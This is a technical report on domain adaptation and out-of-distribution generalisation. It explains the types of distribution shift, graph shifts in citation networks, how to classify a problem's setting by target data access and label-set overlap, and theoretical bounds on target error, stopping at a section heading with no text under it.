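# Domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalisation: how access to target data and the overlap of label sets decide which methods apply

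## What a distribution shift is

Domain adaptation and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation are branches of machine learning that deal with *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on. Lecture notes from MIT's machine-learning course *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) give everyday examples: a financial market changes over time, two hospitals serve different populations, and users of a speech recogniser have different accents. Domain adaptation prepares a model for one particular new body of data, using some of that data to do so. OOD generalisation has no such data, and aims for a model that works well on data nobody has collected yet.

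### Inputs, labels and ordinary training

In a classification problem, each example has an *input* x, such as an image or the words of a document, and a *label* y, the class a model should predict. The *joint distribution* P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. The labelled training data come from the *source* distribution Pₛ, and the model has to work on data from the *target* distribution Pₜ. Each of these distributions is called a *domain*. A distribution shift means that Pₛ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ(x, y).

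An input does not always determine its label. For example, a paper titled "Learning to index" could belong to databases or to artificial intelligence, so P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, is split between the two. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls this stochastic labelling, and treats the case where every input has exactly one correct label as a special case. Stochastic labelling allows for labelling mistakes and for factors that the input does not record.

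Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n labelled source examples and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction departs from the true label, ERM picks the model h with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the examples include enough independent draws from the source, a low average is good evidence of low error on further source examples. The formula does not refer to the target. ERM is still the baseline for every other method, and it is not easy to beat. Zheng and Teng observe in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that it sometimes outperforms methods designed for out-of-distribution tasks.

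### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two different ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The left-hand split corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, and the right-hand split to drawing a label and then an input with that label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes each standard shift as a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.

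A toy example shows the differences. Suppose a library sorts papers into "databases" and "other", and the only input is whether the title contains the word "query". Of 100 source papers, 50 have the word, and 40 of those are database papers. Of the 50 without it, 10 are database papers. ERM learns to predict "databases" if the word is there and "other" if not, which is right for 80 of the 100 papers.

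**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) with P(y | x) fixed. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable; *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to Shimodaira in 2000.) Here the word becomes rare, but means what it did before:

| | "query": databases | "query": other | no "query": databases | no "query": other | Database share with / without the word |
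|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% / 20% |
| Target | 8 | 2 | 18 | 72 | 80% / 20% |

The old rule is still right for 80 papers in 100, so a covariate shift can be harmless. Problems arise when the target contains many inputs that were rare in the source, because the model had few examples of them to learn from. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, identify this as the likely way for a model's probabilities to become inaccurate. The number of database papers also fell from 50 to 26 under this covariate shift, so a change in class proportions does not prove label shift.

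**Label shift** is a change in P(y) with P(x | y) fixed. Database papers become rare, but their titles look as they always did:

| | "query": databases | "query": other | no "query": databases | no "query": other | Share with the word: databases / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% / 20% |
| Target | 8 | 18 | 2 | 72 | 80% / 20% |

Only 8 of the 26 target titles with "query" belong to database papers, or 31%, compared with 80% in the source. The old rule still gets 80 papers right, but a librarian who filed everything under "other" would now get 90 right. González and colleagues point out that a change in the class proportions alters both P(x) and P(y | x), which is why a model's probabilities need recalibrating even though each class looks the same as before. Researchers also call this prior probability shift or target shift.

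**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), the labelling rule itself. Suppose the target library files papers about web queries under information retrieval:

| | "query": databases | "query": other | no "query": databases | no "query": other | Titles with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Target | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The old rule's accuracy drops to 60%, although the two collections of titles are indistinguishable. P(x) does not change in this example, but it can. González and colleagues mention a virus that mutates and produces new symptoms, which changes both the inputs and their meaning. They exclude such cases from their experiments because the problem becomes essentially unlearnable when nothing stays constant between source and target.

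Which description fits a real problem depends mostly on what we assume about causes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives an example of each shift. Posts on two social media platforms differ in subject and style, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either, so covariate shift is a reasonable assumption. A medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people differs from the general population in how common the disease is, but the disease looks the same in both. This is an example of label shift, which suits cases where the label produces the input, just as diseases cause symptoms in the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. The paper's example of concept shift is a newspaper's division into local and world news, where the same article changes class with the city of publication.

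These are idealisations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common adaptation tasks, and studies a shift that combines them. A single shift can also meet both definitions. If two classes occupy separate ranges of values, changing only the class proportions changes P(x), but every input keeps its single correct label.

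*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also counts a change in P(x | y) as concept shift. The covariate-shift table above would qualify under that definition, since the share of database papers with "query" in the title falls from 80% to 31%. In this report, concept shift always means a change in P(y | x).

### Graphs and graph neural networks

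Much of the work on shift concerns images and text, where examples are not linked to each other. Other data comes as a *graph*, a set of *nodes* joined by *edges*, where each node has a list of numbers called its *features*. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features might record which words appear in each title. A graph is stored as a feature matrix X, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In *node classification*, the model predicts a label for each node, such as a paper's topic. In *graph classification*, each example is a whole graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the model predicts a label for it, such as "toxic" or "not toxic".

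A *graph neural network* (GNN) computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, through a procedure called message passing. Each node's initial representation is its features. In each layer, every node combines its current representation with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a small trainable transformation. After two layers, a node's representation also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and each further layer extends this by one more step. A final classifier predicts a label from the representation.

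Qiao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation in Graph Transfer Learning*, build on a common version, the graph convolutional network (GCN). For ordinary unweighted edges its layer amounts to

hᵥ′ = σ( W · Σ hᵤ / √(dᵤ dᵥ) )

where the sum runs over node v and its neighbours u, h is a node's current representation, d is its number of neighbours plus one, W is a matrix of trainable weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. The square root keeps heavily cited papers from swamping the sum. Other GNNs take a plain average or a maximum, or learn how much weight each neighbour deserves.

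### How a graph can shift

In graph data, a shift can occur in the edges as well as in the features and labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, distinguish three kinds of shift. In a feature shift, node features relate differently to labels across the two graphs, as when one archive's titles favour different words from another's. In a structure shift, the pattern of edges relates differently to labels. In a label shift, the class proportions change. The definitions of feature and structure shift assume that features and edges together determine the labels by the same rule in both domains, so both are forms of covariate shift.

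Structure can change in several ways. A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours. *Density* is the fraction of possible edges that exist, so a larger graph with the same average degree is less dense. *Homophily* is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, measured by the share of neighbours in the same class. In the airport networks that Liu and colleagues use, edges are flight routes and labels are levels of traffic. A US airport has about 23 neighbours on average, and 70% of neighbours are in the same class. A European airport has 30 neighbours on average, and 40% are in the same class.

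That is a serious change for a GNN, because a neighbour's class predicts an airport's own class fairly well in the American network but poorly in the European one. A model that learns to rely on neighbours in the first network will still do so in the second, even for an airport whose own features are identical. The shift may count as covariate shift for the graph as a whole, but for a model that works from small neighbourhoods it behaves much like a change in the labelling rule. Liu and colleagues observe that message passing also mixes the three kinds of shift, so a shift in edges appears in the representations alongside any shift in features or class proportions.

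Linked nodes are not independent samples, either. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification* that most adaptation methods treat each example as an independent draw, which is appropriate for images or text but wrong for nodes. In Damke and Hüllermeier's example, a voter's politics may depend partly on the voter's friends. Ten thousand linked nodes therefore contain less independent evidence than ten thousand separate photographs, which weakens the usual argument for ERM even before any shift. Damke and Hüllermeier also argue that sampling nodes from one part of a social network and then applying the model to all of it produces a covariate shift, even if the network itself hasn't changed.

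### Three citation networks

This report uses three citation networks as an example throughout. *Network Together* (2019) introduced them to test whether labels in one network can help classify papers in another. The networks come from separate archives of computer science papers, and the topics are databases, artificial intelligence, computer vision, information security and networking. In the table, the counts, years and links come from Liu and colleagues, and the topic shares come from Qiao and colleagues.

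| Network | Archive and years | Papers | Average neighbours per paper | Same-topic neighbours | Largest / smallest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Association for Computing Machinery, 2000–2010 | 9,360 | 3.32 | 80% | 29.6% / 8.6% |
| Citation | Microsoft Academic Graph, to 2008 | 8,935 | 3.38 | 86% | 26.0% / 7.7% |
| DBLP | DBLP bibliography, 2004–2008 | 5,484 | 2.96 | 82% | 33.0% / 6.0% |

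Each paper's features are the words in its title. Since the archives use different vocabularies, researchers merge them into one list of 6,775 words. Shen and colleagues define the standard task as one where every paper in the source network has a label and no paper in the target network does. The two networks share no papers and have no citations between them, but their topics are the same. Pairing each network as source with every other network as target gives six tasks.

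All three kinds of graph shift are present, in moderate amounts. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) claims that covariate shift applies naturally here. This is plausible for whole graphs, since a paper on computer vision would have the same topic label in any archive. Topic proportions also differ, but much less than among the six national citation networks in the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues' measure of label shift averages 1.15 here and 25.77 for those networks. *Network Together* offers the intuition that papers on the same topic are more likely to share words across networks than to occupy similar positions in the citation graph.

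Qiao and colleagues date the ACM papers to after 2010, but Liu and colleagues and *Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (2025) both give 2000 to 2010. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses a different pair of networks, also called ACM and DBLP, with 7,410 and 5,578 papers and six topics, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the five-topic version.

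### Two questions about any shift

Suppose the source is ACM and the target is DBLP. The methods that can address the shift depend on what target data is available and whether the classes match. There might be topic labels for a few DBLP papers, or the whole unlabelled DBLP network during training, or DBLP papers that arrive only once the model is finished, or nothing. DBLP might cover the same five topics as ACM, lack one of them, or contain a sixth that is not among the ACM labels. According to the MIT notes, one must assume the classes are the same when there are no target labels, and much of the field does assume this. *Dual Reprogramming* drops the assumption and works with target networks that contain topics the source never had. A method that suits one combination of target data and classes can be impossible to run under another, or can run without an error and assign every paper on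 the sixth topic to one of the five.

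## How to tell which setting a problem is in

A *setting* specifies what a learner may use and where the finished model has to work. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) recommend identifying the setting precisely because it determines which techniques can be run and which published scores are fair comparisons. A method with more information has an advantage. They add that the names of settings vary between papers and that authors sometimes mislabel their own settings. It is therefore safer to list what is available before looking up the name.

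### Five questions

1. **Are there any target labels?** With a few, the problem is *semi-supervised* adaptation. With none it is *unsupervised*, even though the source examples all have labels. Labels count as available even if no training step touches them. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that anyone who tunes a model on labelled target examples has used information from the target, and so has anyone who tunes it after looking through the target images by eye.

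2. **Are there unlabelled target inputs, and when do they arrive?** They may be there before training, as when a researcher has the complete DBLP network. They may come afterwards as one stored collection, or in a stream where the model has to answer each input as it comes. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, use "source-free adaptation" for methods that work through the whole stored collection before predicting anything, and "test-time adaptation" for methods that adjust the model while it predicts. A stream has practical limits too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, note that an update may have only one example or a small batch to work with, and that the device running the model needs enough computing power to keep up. If nothing arrives before the model is fixed, the problem is OOD generalisation.

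3. **Is the source data still usable?** If it is, and retraining is affordable, then a stored collection that arrives late makes little difference: one can train again on both domains, which is ordinary domain adaptation. Often the source data is private or has been deleted, and only the trained model remains. In the *black-box* case even the model's weights are out of reach, and the learner can only send it inputs and read its predictions. *On Universal Black-Box Domain Adaptation* (2021) links the interest in this case to security and to the number of models that companies offer only through an interface.

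4. **Is there one target or many?** Zhou and colleagues describe a speech dataset with 1,888 speakers, each of whom counts as a domain. A model for one known speaker can adapt to that person's recordings. A model for customers who have not signed up yet has to generalise, however much data there is from existing ones. If domains arrive one after another and the model must keep working on the old ones, the problem becomes *continual learning*. There can also be several sources with different classes, a case that Yin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, study. The learner then has to work out which classes each source shares with the target.

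5. **Do the source and target have the same classes?** The target may lack some source classes, contain new ones, or both, and often nobody knows. The next part defines these relations.

A method that needs little access to target data can still be used when more is available. Someone who has the whole DBLP network can ignore it and train on ACM alone, but someone who has only ACM cannot use a method that needs data from DBLP. Ignoring available target data usually lowers performance, though. Zhou and colleagues expect test-time training to outperform domain generalisation because it uses the test inputs to update the model.

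### How label sets relate

Let Yₛ be the set of source classes and Yₜ the set of target classes. The *common* classes are Yₛ ∩ Yₜ. The source's private classes are those in Yₛ but not in Yₜ, and the target's private classes are those in Yₜ but not in Yₛ. If ACM is the source and DBLP the target, the possible relations look like this:

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | Yₛ = Yₜ | Both have the same five topics |
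| Partial | Yₜ is a proper subset of Yₛ | DBLP has no security papers |
| Open-set | Yₛ is a proper subset of Yₜ | DBLP has robotics papers as well |
| Mixed | Each has private classes, and some are common | DBLP has robotics papers but no security papers |

*Universal* adaptation covers all four cases, because the learner does not know which one holds. *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019) introduced the setting. The model must label a target input correctly if its class is in both domains, and mark it "unknown" otherwise. It therefore puts all private target classes into a single "unknown" category, and is not expected to tell robotics from graphics if ACM has neither.

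Lifshitz and Wolf (2020), in *A Sample Selection Approach for Universal Domain Adaptation*, likewise describe universal adaptation as a generalisation of all the other variants, and *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self Supervision* explicitly includes closed-set problems. The meaning of "open-set" has changed. According to Lifshitz and Wolf, the original version allowed both domains to have private classes and assumed that the learner knew which classes were common. A later version removed private source classes, and the table uses that definition.

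You and colleagues measure the overlap by what they call *commonness*, the number of shared classes divided by the number of all classes:

ξ = |Yₛ ∩ Yₜ| / |Yₛ ∪ Yₜ|

The Jaccard index ξ measures the overlap of two label sets as the number of shared classes divided by the total number of distinct classes. With 10 shared classes and 5 private to each side, ξ = 10 / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.5. Identical label sets give 1, and label sets with no classes in common give 0. Zhou and colleagues mention person re-identification as an example with no overlap, because the people in the test photographs never appear in training. A classifier trained to recognise the people in the training set can't identify new people, so the system uses its learned representation to match one photograph with another.

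Very different problems can have the same ξ, as the first three rows below show. The last three rows are benchmark splits that Lifshitz and Wolf use, with ξ calculated from each split's class counts.

| Problem | Shared | Private to source | Private to target | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Partial | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Open-set | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Office-31 (office objects) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.32 |
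| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet to Caltech-256 (general objects) | 84 | 916 | 172 | 0.07 |

*Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by reporting source-private, shared and target-private classes separately, each as a proportion of all classes. The mixed problem in the first row becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and the partial one becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). These proportions still count classes, not examples. If DBLP had one topic that ACM lacks, ξ would be 5/6, or 0.83, whether that topic accounted for ten papers or half the network.

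### Knowing the target's classes without its labels

A practitioner can know which classes a target contains without having any target labels. A list of classes is much less information than the class of each input, and it often comes from a source other than labels.

One way to tell is to look at how the data were collected. *Universal Domain Adaptation in Ordinal Regression* (Chidlovskii, Sadek and Wolf, 2021) estimates ages from photographs of faces. Its datasets include UTKFace, which covers ages 1 to 80, and AFAD, which covers 15 to 40. Someone adapting a model from UTKFace to AFAD knows the target's age range without knowing the age of any person in it. This is a partial problem, and the model can restrict its answers to that range. Adapting from AFAD to UTKFace is an open-set problem, because AFAD has no faces of people under 15 or over 40. If each year of age is a class, ξ, the share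 of all classes that appear in both datasets, is 26/80 in either direction.

The label set can also follow from a definition. Every molecule is either toxic or not toxic by a given test, so no third class can appear. Researchers likewise define the traffic levels in the airport networks. An archive's official list of subjects limits what the target can contain, but it is weaker evidence because some subjects may have no papers in the years concerned.

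If neither route works, someone can read a random sample of the target. When a new class makes up a share p of the target, the chance that n independently drawn inputs include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 papers will miss a class with 3% of the papers about 5% of the time, and a class with 1% about 37% of the time. The sample should come from all over the network, since papers that cite each other mostly share a topic. Reading the papers also produces target labels, which moves the problem into a setting with better methods. *Active Universal Domain Adaptation* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2021) makes no assumption about the label sets and uses active learning, in which the learner selects target inputs for a person to label.

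When the relation between the label sets remains unknown, it is safer to treat the problem as universal, because the resulting mistakes are easier to notice. A universal method applied to a closed-set problem will mark some ordinary papers "unknown", but a person can check those papers. If a closed-set method assigns robotics papers to the old topics, its output may not show the mistake. However, according to *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025), universal methods need an additional detector for unknown inputs, which often applies a threshold to the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Somebody has to choose that threshold without target labels to check it against, so it is better to treat the problem as closed-set if there is good evidence that the classes match.

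### OOD generalisation and OOD detection

OOD generalisation and OOD detection have similar names but are different abilities, and a model can be good at either one and bad at the other. Suppose a model trained on ACM receives two unusual DBLP papers. The first is about databases but has a title full of words that were rare in ACM, and the second is about robotics. OOD generalisation is the ability to label the first paper "databases", while OOD detection is the ability to flag the second as something the model was not trained for.

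Mucsányi and colleagues describe two test sets that make the contrast clear, both based on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures, and the right answer is still the original class. ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside the model's 1,000 classes, so the model should have low confidence in every class.

Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues define graph OOD detection as recognising samples that deviate significantly from the training distribution, and treat new classes as a special case. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, define it as deciding whether an example belongs to a class seen in training. The oddly titled database paper might count as OOD under the broader definition, but not under the narrower one. The difference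 matters when a system has to both detect OOD inputs and generalise under shift, because a detector that flags everything unfamiliar will reject the inputs that the generalisation method is supposed to handle.

Open-set and universal adaptation require both aligning the classes that the domains share and detecting target samples from unknown classes. The time-series benchmark divides universal adaptation into these two tasks. Wu and colleagues call the combined problem *open-world learning* when no target data is available.

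### How the surveys classify settings, and where they clash

Wu and colleagues sort graph methods into three groups. Domain adaptation is for observed shifts, where the test-stage data is available during training. OOD learning is for unobserved shifts, where it is not, and continual learning is for shifts that arrive in sequence. They also specify how the training and test classes relate in each group. Domain adaptation allows no new classes in the target. Their formal definition requires both graphs to have the same classes, while their summary table only requires the source to include all the target's classes. In OOD learning, the test data includes all the training classes and may add new ones.

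Even the survey's own contents contradict the pairing. Its adaptation methods include progressive graph learning (PGL), which is meant for targets with additional categories, so the target data is known but contains new classes. Wu and colleagues count OOD generalisation with unchanged classes, where the target data is unknown, as a reduced form of open-world learning. Equal label sets also satisfy both containments in the table, so the most heavily studied case fits either group. Neither group covers unknown target data with only some of the source classes, as when a clinic uses an age model trained on UTKFace on new patients who are all between 15 and 40.

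How much of the target a learner can see and which classes the target contains are separate questions. A collection of DBLP papers covers the same topics whether or not the learner sees it before training. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of research areas has one column for access to target inputs and others for equal and unequal label sets. Adaptation and generalisation each have a tick under both equal and unequal. Mucsányi and colleagues also separate a change of domain from a change of task. In their example of the task changing alone, a model is trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9 from the same dataset.

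The pairing is more accurate as a description of common practice. Much adaptation research assumes that the target has no new classes, and Kaichao You and colleagues proposed the universal setting because existing methods relied heavily on prior knowledge of the label sets. People with a particular target in mind also tend to choose a source that covers its classes. Someone who has seen nothing of the target cannot check for new classes, so it makes sense to plan for them.

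Zhang and colleagues' main classification sorts problems by data access and timing, and leaves out label sets. OOD generalisation has no target data, training-time adaptation has the source and target graphs together, and test-time adaptation starts from a trained model and a target graph, without the source. Liu and Ding, who also worked on that survey, use the same division between training-time and test-time adaptation in *Beyond Generalization* (2024), and split each by whether some target labels are available. This scheme matches the first three questions above much better than Wu and colleagues' does, but it is little help with a problem that has new classes. "Test-time" is also broader here than in Xiao and Snoek's usage, because it includes adaptation to a complete stored graph, which they would call source-free, and permits some target labels, which they exclude.

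An older scheme comes from Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*. They define a domain as a feature space together with P(x), and a task as a label set together with P(y | x). Their categories are:

| Category | Tasks | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive transfer | Different | Target, and sometimes source |
| Transductive transfer | Same, in different domains | Source only |
| Unsupervised transfer | Different | Neither |

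Pan and Yang's taxonomy allows the label set to change only when target labels are available or when neither domain has labels. Open-set and partial adaptation therefore fit none of its categories, because their label sets change and only the source is labelled. Semi-supervised adaptation with unchanged classes also fits awkwardly. Pan and Yang discuss TrAdaBoost, which reweights source examples using a few target labels, under inductive transfer, although it assumes that both domains have the same features and labels.

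Pan and Yang also use "transductive" more loosely than is traditional. Traditionally, all the test inputs must be present during training, and the resulting model cannot classify later ones. Pan and Yang require only that some unlabelled target inputs be available. When a paper calls its method transductive, it helps to check whether the model was scored on the same inputs it adapted to.

### The grid of settings

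Since the two questions are independent, they form a grid. Some cells have well-known names and others have only a description.

| Access to the target | Same classes | Target lacks some source classes | Target has new classes | Relation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some labels during training | Semi-supervised domain adaptation | Semi-supervised partial adaptation | Semi-supervised open-set adaptation | Active universal adaptation, if the learner picks the inputs to label |
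| Unlabelled inputs during training | Unsupervised domain adaptation | Partial domain adaptation | Open-set domain adaptation | Universal domain adaptation |
| Stored unlabelled inputs after training, source data gone | Source-free adaptation | Source-free partial adaptation | Source-free open-set adaptation | Source-free universal adaptation; universal black-box adaptation if the weights are hidden |
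| Unlabelled inputs in a stream after training | Test-time adaptation | Test-time adaptation with absent classes | Open-world test-time adaptation | Open-world test-time adaptation |
| Nothing before the model is fixed | OOD generalisation; domain generalisation if there are several labelled sources | OOD generalisation, with answers limited to the target's classes if they are known | Open-world learning; OOD detection if flagging is the only aim | Open-world learning |

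The "new classes" column includes mixed problems, in which the target also lacks some source classes.

The standard citation task provides labelled ACM papers and the whole unlabelled DBLP network, so it is unsupervised domain adaptation. If a librarian labels fifty DBLP papers, the task moves up a row in the table. If some of those papers are about robotics, a topic with no ACM label, the task also moves to the "new classes" column.

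Adapting an age model from UTKFace to AFAD is partial domain adaptation if the UTKFace photographs are available, and source-free partial domain adaptation if they are not.

The medical problem that first motivated domain generalisation belongs in the bottom left cell. As Zhou and colleagues recount, the aim was to classify cells in blood samples, for instance as lymphocytes or not, using labelled samples from earlier patients. The classes are the same for every patient, but the data distribution differs, and it was impractical to collect data from each new patient and refit the model.

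Liu and Ding mention citation networks that change over time. Suppose a model trained on papers up to 2010 has to label new ones every week, and new topics may appear. The target data arrives as a stream, and how its label set relates to the source label set is unknown, so the problem calls for open-world test-time adaptation. Whether source data is available is harder to settle for graphs, because the new papers cite the old ones and a GNN may need the old papers' features at prediction time even if nobody trains on them again.

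## What unlabelled target data can and cannot establish

Unlabelled target inputs show how far the target data departs from what the source data covers, but not how to label the inputs that fall outside that coverage.

### Two worlds with identical data

Take again the library that sorts papers into "databases" and "other". This time no source title contains the word "ledger", but 70% of target titles do. Call the titles without the word region a and the titles with it region b. To keep the arithmetic simple, every paper in region a is about databases. Region b could go either way:

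| | Share of source | Share of target | Label in world 1 | Label in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region a (no "ledger") | 100% | 30% | databases | databases |
| Region b ("ledger") | 0% | 70% | databases | other |

In both worlds, a learner receives the same labelled papers from region a and the same unlabelled target titles, mostly from region b, so it produces the same classifier. Labelling all of region b "databases" gives no errors in world 1 and a 70% error rate in world 2, and labelling it all "other" does the reverse. Dividing region b between the two labels can lower the higher error rate, but the classifier still mislabels each paper in region b in exactly one world. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 70%, and the higher one is at least 35%.

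Collecting more titles would only make the 70% figure more precise. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because both worlds satisfy that assumption. In each, the same labelling rule applies to source and target.

Unlabelled target data is still useful because it reveals that region b exists, which someone without that data would not know. Someone who knows about the region can label fifty of its papers, withhold predictions for it, or argue from knowledge of the subject that ledger papers belong with databases.

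### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put an upper limit on how badly a source-trained classifier can do. They consider two-class problems and a fixed set H of classifiers that the learner chooses from, such as all linear classifiers. Leaving out the allowance for finite samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

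Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.

The HΔH-divergence, d(S, T), compares the source and target inputs using pairs of classifiers in H. For each pair, the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree may differ between source and target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve:

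λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h gets a target input wrong, either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. When they disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

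In the library example, suppose H contains the four classifiers that give each region one label. The learner can reach zero source error, and λ is zero in both worlds because in each world one of the classifiers makes no errors. Two classifiers that differ only on region b disagree on none of the source and 70% of the target, so ½d is 0.7. The bound on target error is therefore 70%, which equals the unlucky learner's error.

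Now suppose H contains only the two classifiers that treat both regions alike. They disagree on every input in both domains, so the distance is zero. But λ is zero in world 1 and 0.7 in world 2. Narrowing H has moved the 70% from the distance, which one can measure with unlabelled data, to λ, which depends on the target labels.

| Term | What it takes to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source examples kept out of training |
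| Distance | Unlabelled inputs from both domains |
| λ | Labels from both domains |

The distance can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. ½d is 1 minus the sum of the share of source inputs misclassified as target and the share of target inputs misclassified as source. In the library example, the best domain classifier checks whether a title contains "ledger". It misclassifies no source titles and 30% of target titles, so ½d is again 0.7.

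In practice, finding the classifier that best separates the domains is computationally hard, even among linear classifiers. A mediocre one makes the domains look closer than they are, so the calculated upper bound may be too low. The allowance for sampling error can also be very large. Ben-David and colleagues test their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs, with between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, the allowance in their formula is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

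They say the data is too small for meaningful numbers, but they find that the estimated distance ranks sources sensibly. With clothing reviews as the target, training on more distant product types gave higher error. The distance is therefore a reasonable way to choose between candidate sources but a poor way to predict an error rate.

Estimating λ requires knowing the error of h* on the target. As the same paper points out, anyone with enough target labels to measure that error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, the paper treats λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. This argument relies on knowledge of the problem, and in practice there is rarely another way to justify assuming a small λ. The argument fails if the target has a new class, because every classifier limited to the source classes gets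 that class wrong, so λ is at least as large as that class's share of the target.

The bound also suggests making the source error and the distance small together. One way is to reweight the source examples to resemble the target inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can raise λ arbitrarily without anyone noticing. Changing the representation until the two domains look alike carries the same risk. A perfect match also forces some error whenever the class proportions differ between the domains.

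### Assumptions that are not enough

The bound applies to ordinary source training, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can succeed without both a small distance and a small λ, even under covariate shift. When only one of them is small, then for any algorithm and any amount of source data and unlabelled target data, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

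A small distance is not enough, as an example with 200 points along a line shows. The points alternate between target and source, and H contains the cut-off rules, which predict 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Two cut-off rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so ½d is only 0.01. But suppose all the source points are labelled 0 and all the target points 1. A cut-off rule can then label either domain perfectly, but no single rule works for both, and λ is 0.99. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, so no input changes its label. The learner would receive exactly the same data if the target points were all labelled 0.

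For small λ, the paper starts with an example that is also a good test of reweighting. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. ERM puts its cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth of the source but means it predicts 0 for the entire target. Reweighting puts the weight on the source examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so it predicts 1 for the entire target.

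| True target label | λ | ½d | Target error of ERM | Target error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 100% |

A practitioner would see the same data in both rows. Assuming covariate shift would be enough to choose reweighting here, because the source labels above 0.9 are known to be 1. The proof prevents this by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, as on the line of 200 points, so that both target labellings satisfy covariate shift. Shrinking the intervals can make λ arbitrarily small.

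A small distance and a small λ together are sufficient, even for ERM, and the popular covariate shift assumption then adds nothing. This is because "the same input has the same label" is informative only if the same inputs recur. ACM and DBLP have no papers in common, so the assumption is of little use for them unless we also assume that papers with *similar* titles tend to have the same topic.

These worst-case results mean that the success of adapting from ACM to DBLP depends on a fact about labels that no number of DBLP titles can confirm. They don't imply that it will fail. Given the right assumptions, unlabelled target data provably helps. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also find settings where most of those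 examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample need be no larger than in ordinary learning.

### Certifying a classifier or refusing to

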